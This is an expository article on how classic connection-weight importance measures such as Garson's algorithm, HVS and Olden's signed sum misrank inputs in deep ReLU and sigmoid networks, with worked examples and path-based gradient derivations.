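# Why connection weights misjudge the importance of inputs in deep networks with inactive neurons

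## Inputs, weights and neurons that do not respond

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the activity of each gene in a cell, into a prediction. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which is a number that multiplies the signal travelling along it. Training sets the weights. Afterwards, people often want to know how much the network relies on each input, and it seems natural to assume that inputs with larger weights on their outgoing connections matter more. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (2018) still told readers that they could gauge the importance of a network's inputs from the outbound weights of the input neurons.

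Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, argued that scores of this kind are unlikely to work well in networks with more than one layer of neurons between input and output. They reasoned that a neuron's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the neuron is inactive, that is, when its output hardly responds to changes in the signals it receives.

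### How a feedforward network computes its output

In a feedforward network, data move in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers of neurons to the output layer. The input layer holds one number for each input variable, and the output layer produces the prediction, such as a price or a probability for each of several cell types. In the simplest design, every neuron has a connection from every neuron in the layer before it.

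The networks in Song and Li's experiments had two hidden layers, of 40 and 20 neurons, which is small by current standards. But if the inputs are the 784 pixels of a small image, a network of this shape has 31,360 weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer alone, and 800 different paths connect each pixel to each output neuron.

Each hidden neuron carries out two steps. It multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z:

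z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to the pre-activation z and sends the result to the next layer. For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. If its inputs are 2 and 3, then z = (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 3) + 0.2 = −1.8, and the neuron outputs the activation function's value at −1.8.

Without activation functions, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A score computed from weights alone leaves these functions out.

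*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) defines a shallow network as one with a single hidden layer and a deep network as one with two or more. Many networks now have dozens of layers, but this definition is useful here because, as Song and Li point out, researchers developed the older weight scores for networks with a single hidden layer.

### The sigmoid, the ReLU and their slopes

Classical feedforward networks used the logistic sigmoid or its close relative the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), while modern ones mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and its variants, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026). The sigmoid is

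s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and it squeezes any pre-activation, however large, into the range between 0 and 1. The ReLU is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

which leaves positive pre-activations as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

Judging how much an input matters requires the slope of the activation function as well as its output. The activation slope is the derivative of the activation function at the neuron's current pre-activation. If the pre-activation changes by a small amount, the output changes by roughly the slope times that amount. With a slope of 1, the output changes by the full amount, with a slope of 0.25 it changes by a quarter as much, and with a slope of 0 it does not change.

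The derivative of the sigmoid s is e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which equals s(1 − s) because 1 − s is e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). The university course chapter *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* gives the full proof. The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a pre-activation of zero, where s is one half. The ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive pre-activation and 0 for every negative one. It has no derivative at exactly zero, so programmers set the value there to 0 or 1 by convention.

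| Pre-activation | Sigmoid output | Sigmoid slope | ReLU output | ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 10 | 1 |

The sigmoid's slope at 10 is more than five thousand times smaller than its slope at zero. Increasing the pre-activation from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.23, but increasing it from 10 to 11 raises the output by about 0.00003.

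### Inactive, saturated and dead neurons

A neuron is inactive at a given input when its activation slope there is zero or close to zero. Song and Li give the examples of a sigmoid neuron whose pre-activation is far from zero and a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative. Such a sigmoid neuron is usually called saturated, and *Wireless Networks Design in the Era of Deep Learning* (2019) describes its output as staying roughly constant even when its input changes a good deal.

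An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights. A saturated sigmoid outputs a constant, near 0 if the pre-activation is very negative and near 1 if it is very positive. When the output is near 1, the next layer receives almost the full outgoing weight, which acts like an addition to the next neuron's bias. The weight can therefore shift the level of the network's output. But a small change in an input variable does not pass through either kind of neuron to later layers.

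Whether a neuron is inactive depends on the example as well as on the neuron itself. The neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 had a pre-activation of −1.8, so as a ReLU it was inactive. If its second input changes from 3 to 1 and its weights stay the same, the pre-activation becomes 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the neuron is active.

A dead neuron is a ReLU neuron that is inactive for every example in the data. According to *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025), its weights and bias stop changing during training, and no gradient passes back through it to the neurons that feed it. The course chapter calls the condition irreversible, while *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) holds that ReLU neurons can become active again and rarely stay dead throughout training. Recovery is possible because earlier layers may still receive gradients through other neurons, and the resulting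 weight changes can push the dead neuron's pre-activation back above zero. After training, the weights are fixed, so a neuron that is dead on a given set of data stays dead on it.

Papers define inactive neurons differently. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive only if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Song and Li's argument depends on a looser definition, in which a neuron may be inactive for one image and active for the next.

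Newer activation functions blur the boundary between active and inactive neurons. The leaky ReLU typically keeps a slope of 0.01 for negative pre-activations. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU and the default in the BERT and GPT language models, has a slope of about −0.012 at a pre-activation of −3. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate criterion for each family of functions: outputs close to 1 or −1 for the tanh, outputs near zero for the ReLU, and outputs that are low relative to the batch for functions such as the leaky ReLU. In networks with these newer functions, the number of neurons counted as inactive depends on the chosen threshold.

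### What "importance" can mean

People want importance scores for different reasons. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contrasts an engineer, who wants to check that a model they have built works, with a scientist, who uses a model to learn about nature. The engineer may be content with a model that uses only some of the genes related to a disease, as long as it predicts well, but the scientist wants to find all of them.

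Song and Li's aim was closer to the scientist's. They wanted to do variable selection, which means picking out the inputs with real predictive power. One of their datasets recorded the activity of 1,046 genes in 5,282 cells from the mouse brain, and the network classified each cell by which of two stages of development it had reached. Their procedure kept 145 genes, and a list of that length can help biologists decide which experiments to run next. They also applied the procedure to images of handwritten 4s and 9s, where a reader can judge the result by eye. The pixels that matter should be those around the top of the digit, which is open in a 4 and closed in a 9, and those around the hook at the bottom.

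"Importance" has at least three meanings in this work. One is sensitivity, or how much the network's output changes when the input changes slightly. The natural measure of sensitivity is a derivative, which describes only one point. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort importance measures by what it would take for an input to count as irrelevant, and they separate a function whose derivative is zero at one point from a function that ignores the input everywhere. For example, ReLU(x − 5) has a derivative of zero at x = 2, so small changes in x have no effect there, but the output is 0 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 6.

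Importance may also mean how much accuracy is lost when an input is removed. An analyst can keep the trained model and shuffle the input's values among the examples, so that they no longer carry information, or can train a new model without the input. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, did both for a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Both methods ranked temperature, season and humidity among the six most important variables, but ordered the variables differently.

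Finally, someone may ask whether the input is related to the target, the quantity that the network is supposed to predict. This is a question about the data, not about any model, and it can be asked in two ways. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor may ask whether a biomarker is associated with a disease at all, or whether measuring it adds anything once the other biomarkers are available. The two answers can differ. Suppose that the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it.

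These meanings can differ even in very small models. Raskutti and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal, x₁ = x₂, and a model that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ and predicts the target perfectly. The model is sensitive to x₁, with a derivative of one half, and x₁ is related to the target. Yet a new model trained without x₁ could be just as accurate, because x₂ contains the same information.

Ewald and colleagues describe a different failure. The two inputs are again always equal, but the target is random noise unrelated to them, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. On the original data the inputs cancel, so the prediction is always zero and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3. Both sensitivity and accuracy under shuffling therefore indicate that x₁ matters to the model, even though it is unrelated to the target.

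A score computed from a trained network's weights can at best describe how that network behaves. Whether it also identifies the variables that matter in the data depends on how well the network fits. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the general point that importance calculated from an inaccurate model need not reflect importance in the process that produced the data.

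Song and Li ran into the problem with a measure that uses derivatives instead of weights. In one of their simulations, 64 of 784 variables differed between two classes, and only in the spread of their values. A network trained on all 784 misclassified 49.42 per cent of the test examples, barely better than chance, and the procedure that started from this network kept on average only 23 of the 64 relevant variables. Song and Li attributed the missed variables to the poor initial network. Likewise, when a weight score misses a variable known to be relevant, the fault may lie in the score or in the network, and a fair test of their claim about weights has to distinguish these causes.

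## How the classic measures turn weights into importance scores

In the 1990s, critics often complained that the neural networks used in business and science could not explain their predictions. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, attributed this problem to too much information. An analyst or manager can see every weight in a trained network but can do little with such a long list.

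Several researchers therefore proposed formulas that condense the weights into one score per input. These scores take little computation because they need only the trained network. Ammar and Al-Shalfan (2015), in *On Attack-Relevant Ranking of Network Features*, used one such formula to rank 41 features of computer-network connections for detecting attacks. They noted that deleting one feature at a time instead requires a separate training run for each feature.

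In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) examined sixteen ways of selecting inputs by analysing a trained network. Four formulas cover the main ways of using the weights: the input-weight sum, Garson's shares, HVS and the signed connection-weight sum.

A small network makes them easy to compare. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, feed two ReLU neurons, A and B, whose outputs feed a single output neuron that has no activation function:

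A = ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)

B = ReLU(0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 1)

output = 2A + 3B

For inputs in this range, A's pre-activation lies between 1 and 2, and B's lies between 0.7 and 1.1. Both neurons are therefore always active, and the network simplifies to 1.9x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 5. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1.9 to the output, and raising x₂ from 0 to 1 subtracts 0.5, so x₁ has almost four times the effect of x₂.

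In the formulas, wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and vⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to the output. Vertical bars denote absolute value.

### The input-weight sum

The simplest measure adds up the absolute weights on the connections that leave an input:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

In the example, x₁ scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and x₂ scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Dropping the signs prevents a positive weight to one neuron from cancelling a negative weight to another.

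Song and Li credit this measure to a 1995 book chapter by Tarun Sen, Robert Oliver and Nilanjan Sen on predicting corporate mergers. Predicting takeover targets correctly can be very profitable, but, according to Sen and Gibbs (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Corporate Takeover Model Using Neural Networks*, researchers had had little success with statistical methods such as logistic regression. Neural networks could fit more complicated patterns, but they could also memorise quirks of the data. Sen et al. (2004), in *Improving prediction of neural networks*, addressed this problem in models of mergers and bankruptcies by removing the inputs that contributed least, which an importance score could identify. They found that adding variables that seem relevant does not necessarily improve prediction.

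The obvious weakness of the input-weight sum is that it ignores the weights after the first layer. If neuron A's output weight were 0 instead of 2, the neuron would have no effect on the output, and the network would compute 0.3x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 3. The second input would then matter three times as much as the first, but the scores would still be 0.9 and 0.5. Song and Li also argue that a large weight in the input layer does not mean much if the later connections are small.

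### Garson's shares

In 1991 David Garson published an article on interpreting connection weights in the magazine *AI Expert*. The measure named after him starts from the hidden neurons. For each one, it divides the incoming weight among the inputs:

share of input i in neuron j = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

The incoming weights of neuron A have absolute values of 0.8 and 0.2, so its shares are 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. Neuron B has incoming weights of 0.1 and 0.3, which gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging over the two neurons gives x₁ a score of 0.525 and x₂ a score of 0.475. The shares add up to 1, unlike the input-weight sums, and a hidden neuron with unusually large incoming weights cannot dominate the result.

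This calculation has not yet used the output weights, and whether they belong in it depends on which publication one reads. In *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which applies the measure to forecasts of radon levels in an underground laboratory, the output weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

|wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ vⱼ|

Every term contains the same vⱼ, so it cancels, leaving the plain share. The same cancellation occurs in the source code of NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a function in a widely available R package. The code multiplies each input weight by the output weight and then, for each hidden neuron, divides by the total over the inputs. The multiplication has no effect unless an output weight is exactly zero, in which case the code divides zero by zero. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally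 Bonded SRP Composites* omits the output weights from its formula and gets the same scores.

Mak and Blanning print a different formula. They divide by the input weights alone and then multiply by the output weight, which therefore survives:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) × |vⱼ|, divided by the total of this quantity over all inputs

*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content* uses this version too. In the example, x₁ gets (0.8 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) = 2.35 and x₂ gets (0.2 × 2) + (0.75 × 3) = 2.65. Dividing by the total of 5 gives 0.47 and 0.53. x₂ now ranks above x₁ because neuron B, where x₂ has the larger share, also has the larger output weight.

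*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes a third version, which sums the absolute products of the weights from input to output and scales only at the end. This would give x₁ a score of 1.9 / 3.2 = 0.59 and x₂ a score of 0.41.

It is unclear from these accounts which version was Garson's. According to *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, the original algorithm omitted the output weights and a modified version added them. Mak and Blanning, writing only seven years after Garson, attributed the version with output weights to him and thought it emphasized those weights more than a rival measure did.

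The difference matters for any study that reports results for "Garson's algorithm". If the output weight cancels, the measure, like the input-weight sum, counts a hidden neuron the same whether the output depends on it heavily or barely at all. In a network with several outputs, this version would also give every output the same ranking of inputs, since only the output weights distinguish one output from another. The R function accepts only one output.

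### HVS: shares passed back through the network

Méziane Yacoub and Younès Bennani introduced their Heuristic for Variable Selection (HVS) in 1997 to choose inputs and simplify the network. In *Features Selection and Architecture Optimization in Connectionist Systems* (2000), they used the measure to search for the best network obtainable from a given starting structure, on regression and classification problems. They also extended it to time-delay networks, which process sequences.

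HVS applies the idea of shares to every layer. With one hidden layer and one output, in the form that Ammar and Al-Shalfan give, the first step is to find each hidden neuron's share of the weight that arrives at the output:

Cⱼ = |vⱼ| / Σₘ |vₘ|

The second step divides each hidden neuron's contribution among the inputs, in proportion to their weights into it:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) × Cⱼ

In the example, the output weights are 2 and 3, so neuron A's share of the total output weight is 0.4 and neuron B's is 0.6. The score of x₁ is (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.47, and that of x₂ is (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.75 × 0.6) = 0.53.

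Mak and Blanning's version of Garson's measure gives these same scores. In their formula, each hidden neuron's shares add up to 1, so the total over all inputs is the sum of the absolute output weights. Dividing by this total turns |vⱼ| into Cⱼ. HVS therefore gives the same scores as their version when the network has one hidden layer and one output. Unlike the version in which the output weight cancels, HVS takes that weight into account, and it also includes a rule for extending the calculation to more layers.

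The rule works backwards from the output. Ben-Hdech, Ghanou and El Qadi (2017), in *Hybrid Method HVS-MRMR for Variable Selection in Multilayer Artificial Neural Network Classifier*, set it out as follows. Every output neuron has a contribution of 1. The contribution of any other neuron j is

Cⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢⱼ Cᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons i that neuron j feeds, and πᵢⱼ is the absolute weight from j to i divided by the total absolute weight arriving at i. In other words, a neuron collects a part of the contribution of each neuron it feeds, and the size of that part is its share of the incoming weight. An input is treated in the same way as a hidden neuron. Since the shares at each neuron add up to 1, the contributions in every layer add up to the number of outputs.

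The shape of the sigmoid gives a reason to divide by the total incoming weight instead of just multiplying the weights along each path. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so however large a neuron's incoming weights are, the neuron can change the next pre-activation by no more than the size of its outgoing weight. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has a bias of zero and one of its inputs switches from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0. With a weight of 4 on that input, the neuron's output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. With a weight of 8, it rises to 0.9997. Doubling the weight increases the effect by less than 4 per cent, but it would double a score based on a plain product of weights. Dividing by the total limits each neuron's inputs to a fixed amount of credit.

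However, HVS discards the overall size of each neuron's incoming weights. A neuron with incoming weights of 0.001 and 0.003 has the same shares as one with weights of 1 and 3, although the first neuron's output hardly varies. The ReLU also has no upper limit, so the squashing argument does not apply to it. In the example network, the weights into neuron A total 1 and those into neuron B only 0.4, but normalising treats the two totals as equal, so HVS places x₂ first. Without normalisation, the absolute path products are 1.9 for x₁ and 1.3 for x₂, which is the right order.

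Ben-Hdech and colleagues describe selecting variables by training the network, computing the HVS scores, removing the input with the lowest score, and repeating these steps until only one input is left. Their own variant combines HVS with a second score, then uses a statistical test to pick the smallest set of inputs whose error is close to that of the best network in the series. Retraining after each removal lets the remaining weights adjust, so the scores may change from one step to the next.

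Yacoub and Bennani expected HVS to remove redundant inputs as well as uninformative ones. But Ben-Hdech and colleagues later wrote that it does not account for redundancy among the variables, and they added their second score for that reason. Ammar and Al-Shalfan recommended removing correlations from the inputs before using HVS.

### The signed connection-weight sum

All three measures so far drop the signs of the weights. Suppose that an input raises the output through one hidden neuron and lowers it through another. The two effects partly cancel in the network, but an absolute measure adds them together. The signed connection-weight sum lets them cancel:

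Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The paths from x₁ contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which sum to 1.9. The paths from x₂ contribute 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and −0.3 × 3 = −0.9, which sum to −0.5. An analyst ranks the inputs by the absolute value of the score and reads the direction of the effect from its sign.

The formula is usually named after Julian Olden. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) recommended it over Garson's measure after comparing the methods on simulated data. They were responding to neural networks' reputation in ecology as a "black box". Mak and Blanning describe an older measure by Yoon and colleagues that computes the same signed sums, then scales them relative to all the inputs. Olden and colleagues' version omits the scaling, so the scores have no fixed total. The NeuralNetTools documentation page *Variable importance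 using connection weights* warns users not to compare scores between models.

The scores of 1.9 and −0.5 are also the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the simplified formula for the network's output. The scores match the coefficients in any network whose hidden neurons all pass their pre-activations on unchanged, because the network is then a weighted sum. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes the same point about networks with linear activation functions, where the model's coefficients directly show each input's contribution. Of the four measures, only the signed sum is exact in such networks.

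| Measure | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-weight sum | 0.9 | 0.5 | x₁ |
| Garson's shares, output weight cancels | 0.525 | 0.475 | x₁ |
| Garson's shares, output weight kept | 0.47 | 0.53 | x₂ |
| HVS | 0.47 | 0.53 | x₂ |
| Signed connection-weight sum | 1.9 | −0.5 | x₁ |
| Actual change in output when the input rises from 0 to 1 | 1.9 | −0.5 | x₁ |

The measures disagree here even though both hidden neurons are always active. So when a weight score ranks inputs poorly in a real network, inactive neurons are only one possible cause. Normalisation and the loss of signs can also be responsible.

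*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the signed sum ignores all biases and activation functions. In the NeuralNetTools documentation's example, one of the two hidden neurons has incoming weights of 1.49 and 0.16 and a bias of 13.12. If this were a sigmoid neuron and the inputs lay between −1 and 1, its pre-activation would never fall below 11.4 and its slope would never exceed 0.00002, so the neuron would be saturated for every example. With a bias of zero, the same neuron would respond strongly, but the signed sum and Garson's shares would be unchanged.

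### Why the setting was one hidden layer

Song and Li list Garson's article, the merger chapter and HVS among the weight measures. They remark that researchers developed such measures for one hidden layer, which fits the practice of the time. In 1989, mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Mak and Blanning cite this work when they write that one hidden layer may be appropriate for simple continuous functions, but they add that more complicated cases may require two or more.

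There were also practical reasons. Sigmoid networks became harder to train as layers were added, because each sigmoid multiplies the gradient by a factor of at most 0.25. Datasets were often small too, and Sen et al. warn that extra neurons and hidden layers help a network memorise the peculiarities of its data. Mak and Blanning used a network to decide whether a company should launch a new product. It had seven inputs and three hidden neurons, which meant only 21 weights between the inputs and the hidden layer and three more leading to the output. Its data came from the judgements of 36 business students.

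Researchers wrote the formulas for importance measures to suit the networks that people used at the time. Mak and Blanning define their notation for one hidden layer and use it to compare the existing measures. In 2015, Ammar and Al-Shalfan still gave the HVS formula for a single hidden layer, and they compared scores from networks with 16 to 20 hidden neurons.

The formulas are also simple to interpret in a network with one hidden layer, where an input has exactly one path to the output through each hidden neuron. Each path consists of two weights with one activation function between them, and a change in the input gets through if the neuron is active. With two hidden layers, each path passes through two neurons, and the change is lost along that path if either is inactive.

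Even a single activation function is enough to cause an error, however, and Mak and Blanning had identified the omission two decades before Song and Li. To find how fast the output changes with an input, they multiplied the rates of change at each step along a path. The weights supply the rates into and out of the hidden neuron. The missing factor is the hidden neuron's own slope, which neither Garson's measure nor that of Yoon and colleagues contains. Mak and Blanning proposed to estimate it by averaging the sigmoid's slope over the training examples, and then to use

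Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (average slope of neuron j) × vⱼ

scaled relative to all the inputs. A hidden neuron that is saturated on nearly every example has an average slope close to zero, so its paths add almost nothing to the score, whatever their weights.

### Formulas that run to any depth

Although these measures were meant for one hidden layer, some of the formulas work for any number. Ammar and Al-Shalfan point out that the HVS formulas generalise to several hidden layers and several outputs, and they give the calculation as a short program. The program finds a neuron's contribution by calling itself for every neuron in the next layer until it reaches the output.

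To see it at work, suppose that neurons A and B from the example no longer feed the output directly but feed a second hidden layer with two neurons, C and D. Neuron C receives A with a weight of 3 and B with a weight of 1. Neuron D receives A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of −1. The output receives C with a weight of 1 and D with a weight of −4. HVS then proceeds from the output back to the inputs:

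| Neuron or input | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 / 5 | 0.2 |
| D | 4 / 5 | 0.8 |
| A | (0.75 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) | 0.55 |
| B | (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) | 0.45 |
| x₁ | (0.8 × 0.55) + (0.25 × 0.45) | 0.5525 |
| x₂ | (0.2 × 0.55) + (0.75 × 0.45) | 0.4475 |

The calculation doesn't use the biases or activation functions of A, B, C and D, so its result is the same whether or not these neurons are active.

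The signed sum extends in the same way. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* gives a rule that works backward from the output. Each neuron's score is the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the score of the neuron it leads to. In the network with two hidden layers, A scores (3 × 1) + (1 × −4) = −1 and B scores (1 × 1) + (−1 × −4) = 5. The inputs then score −0.3 and −1.7, so this time the signed sum ranks x₂ first, while HVS ranks x₁ first.

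Some researchers applied weight measures to deeper networks early on. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), Gedeon proposed one in 1997 that uses only the weights from the inputs to the first two hidden layers, for simplicity and speed. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) bases its measure of hidden neurons' influence on Garson's algorithm. This measure works for networks of any depth by multiplying the matrices of absolute weights from all the later layers.

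In NeuralNetTools, the function for Garson's shares stops with an error if the network has more than one hidden layer. The function for the signed sum accepts any number of hidden layers, and its documentation includes an example with three layers of 5, 7 and 6 neurons.

"Developed for one hidden layer" therefore describes where researchers devised and tested these measures more than what the formulas can handle. HVS and the signed sum give a score for every input of a deep network, but Song and Li question whether those scores still have any connection to the inputs' influence when some neurons are inactive.

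## What the mathematics shows about weights and influence

In a short review of earlier measures, Song and Li call path products, the products of the weights along each route from an input to the output, better than the input-weight sum. However, they expect inactive neurons to make both less reliable in deeper networks. They give no derivation and write only that the scores are "unlikely to work well".

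An inactive neuron blocks small changes in its input, whatever its outgoing weights. The argument bases a prediction about deep networks on this fact, but the prediction needs more support because networks with one hidden layer have inactive neurons too. The derivative of the network's output shows exactly what a weight score leaves out and how much the number of layers matters.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

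The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to an input. Suppose input xᵢ feeds neuron j in the first hidden layer with weight wᵢⱼ, j feeds neuron k in the second hidden layer with weight uⱼₖ, and k feeds the output y with weight vₖ. Let gⱼ and gₖ be the slopes of the two neurons' activation functions at the current example.

If xᵢ rises by a small amount δ, the pre-activation of neuron j changes by wᵢⱼδ, and its output changes by gⱼ times as much. The weight uⱼₖ multiplies this change on its way to neuron k, the slope gₖ multiplies it again, and finally vₖ does. Along this one path, the output therefore changes by wᵢⱼ gⱼ uⱼₖ gₖ vₖ δ. Adding up all the paths and dividing by δ gives the gradient:

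∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ (wᵢⱼ uⱼₖ vₖ) × (gⱼ gₖ)

The same reasoning works for any number of layers. Let Pₚ be the path product of path p and let Gₚ be the product of the slopes of the hidden neurons on it. Then

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σₚ Pₚ Gₚ

where the sum runs over all paths that start at xᵢ. In a ReLU network, Gₚ is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise, so each path is either open or closed. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, prove this version: the derivative with respect to an input is the sum of the path products of its open paths. In a sigmoid network, no path closes completely, but Gₚ can be very small.

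A path product is one of these terms with every slope set to 1. The signed connection-weight sum is therefore the gradient of a network that has the same weights but whose hidden neurons all output their pre-activations unchanged.

People who use these scores sometimes overlook the missing factor. In a SAS user forum, rboire proposed scoring each variable by its input-layer weights alone, arguing that all the later weights map back to every input. Brett Wujek, a SAS employee, replied that such a weight is only a small part of a complicated function, and that tracing an input's effect on the output requires applying the chain rule through every layer.

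For ReLU networks, the path formula describes the output as well as the gradient, because a ReLU's output is its slope times its pre-activation. Each open path adds its path product times the value of its starting input to the output. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove this for networks that also have biases, pooling and connections that skip layers. They treat each bias as the start of its own paths. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) also splits each term into a path's "value", which depends only on weights, and its "activity". *GLAI* (2025) and *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) contain similar theorems.

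The gradient describes the effect of a small change in an input, and its average over a range describes the effect of a larger one. If xᵢ moves from a to b while the other inputs stay fixed, the output changes by (b − a) times the average gradient between a and b. A path that is open for a third of that interval adds a third of its path product to the average. So a neuron that is inactive at the starting point can still affect the output if the change is large enough to activate it.

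### An upper limit on the gradient

Every slope in a ReLU network is 0 or 1. Setting all the slopes to 1 and dropping the signs of the path products can only increase the total, so

|∂y/∂xᵢ| ≤ Σₚ |Pₚ|

The sum of absolute path products is thus an upper limit on the size of the gradient at every example. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so in a sigmoid network the limit shrinks by a factor of four for each hidden layer:

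|∂y/∂xᵢ| ≤ (1/4)ᴸ Σₚ |Pₚ|

where L is the number of hidden layers. The slope of the tanh can reach 1, which gives the same limit as for the ReLU. The GELU's slope peaks at about 1.13, so its limit is slightly higher and grows with depth.

Gonon and colleagues prove a related bound for input changes of any size. If no input changes by more than a given amount, the output changes by at most that amount times the sum of the absolute path products from all inputs and biases. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is linear and the bound follows from the path formula. A straight line between two inputs crosses a finite number of these linear regions, so adding the bounds for the separate stretches gives a bound for the whole line.

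An input with a very low absolute path sum therefore cannot have much influence, but an input with a high sum may also have little, because the real gradient can be far below the limit. Gonon and colleagues computed the total for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained to classify photographs, and got 1.3 × 10³⁰. The network has about 150,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so the average is nearly 10²² per input-output pair. For the deeper ResNets they tried, the total was too large for the computer's 32-bit number format.

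They also removed small weights from ResNet-18 in repeated rounds, with retraining. The total shrank by a factor of roughly three to ten each round, reaching about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the network was more accurate on test images than the original, so the total can fall more than a hundred-thousandfold without any loss of accuracy. These figures describe the network as a whole and do not show that the sums rank its inputs wrongly. But a limit this loose is a poor guide to an input's actual gradient.

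### When signed path products are exact

The signed sum has a different kind of guarantee. Suppose that all the neurons in the first hidden layer have the same slope c₁, all those in the next layer have the same slope c₂, and so on. Every path then has the same slope product, and

∂y/∂xᵢ = c₁c₂…c_L × Oᵢ

where Oᵢ is the signed connection-weight sum. The factor in front is the same for every input, so the ranking is exactly right.

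Linear networks always meet this condition, and a ReLU network meets it on any example where all neurons are active. A sigmoid network approximately meets it when all pre-activations are close to zero, because every slope is then about 1/4.

Low slopes alone do not make the signed sum rank inputs incorrectly. If every neuron in a sigmoid network were saturated to the same degree, the gradients would be close to zero, but the signed sum would still put the inputs in the right order. The order can be wrong only when neurons in the same layer have different slopes.

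HVS and the input-weight sum have no such guarantee. In the small network with neurons A and B, HVS ranked the inputs wrongly even though both neurons were always active.

### Cancellation between paths

Unlike the absolute measures, the signed sum that Olden and colleagues recommended lets positive and negative paths cancel. This is a mistake when the paths are active for different inputs. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Its path products are 1 and −1, so the signed sum is zero, even though the gradient is 1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x. The paths never cancel because they are never active for the same x. The absolute sum is the better guide here, but neither measure is reliable in general unless we know which neurons are active.

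Cancellation can be very large. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, compare sums over paths with and without cancellation. The sum grows exponentially with depth if all the weights are positive, because nothing cancels. Cancellation prevents this growth if the weights average zero, as they do in a network before training, and the layers get wider as the network gets deeper.

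Balduzzi and colleagues analyse random networks in which each layer has N neurons, the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/N, and the output is the sum of the last hidden layer. With half the neurons in each layer active, the gradient has a standard deviation of 1 at any depth. If the weights are normally distributed, the average absolute weight is √(4/πN), and an input's absolute path products add up to (4N/π)^(L/2) on average, where L is the number of hidden layers. With 100 neurons per layer, this sum is about 127 for two hidden layers and about 183,000 for five.

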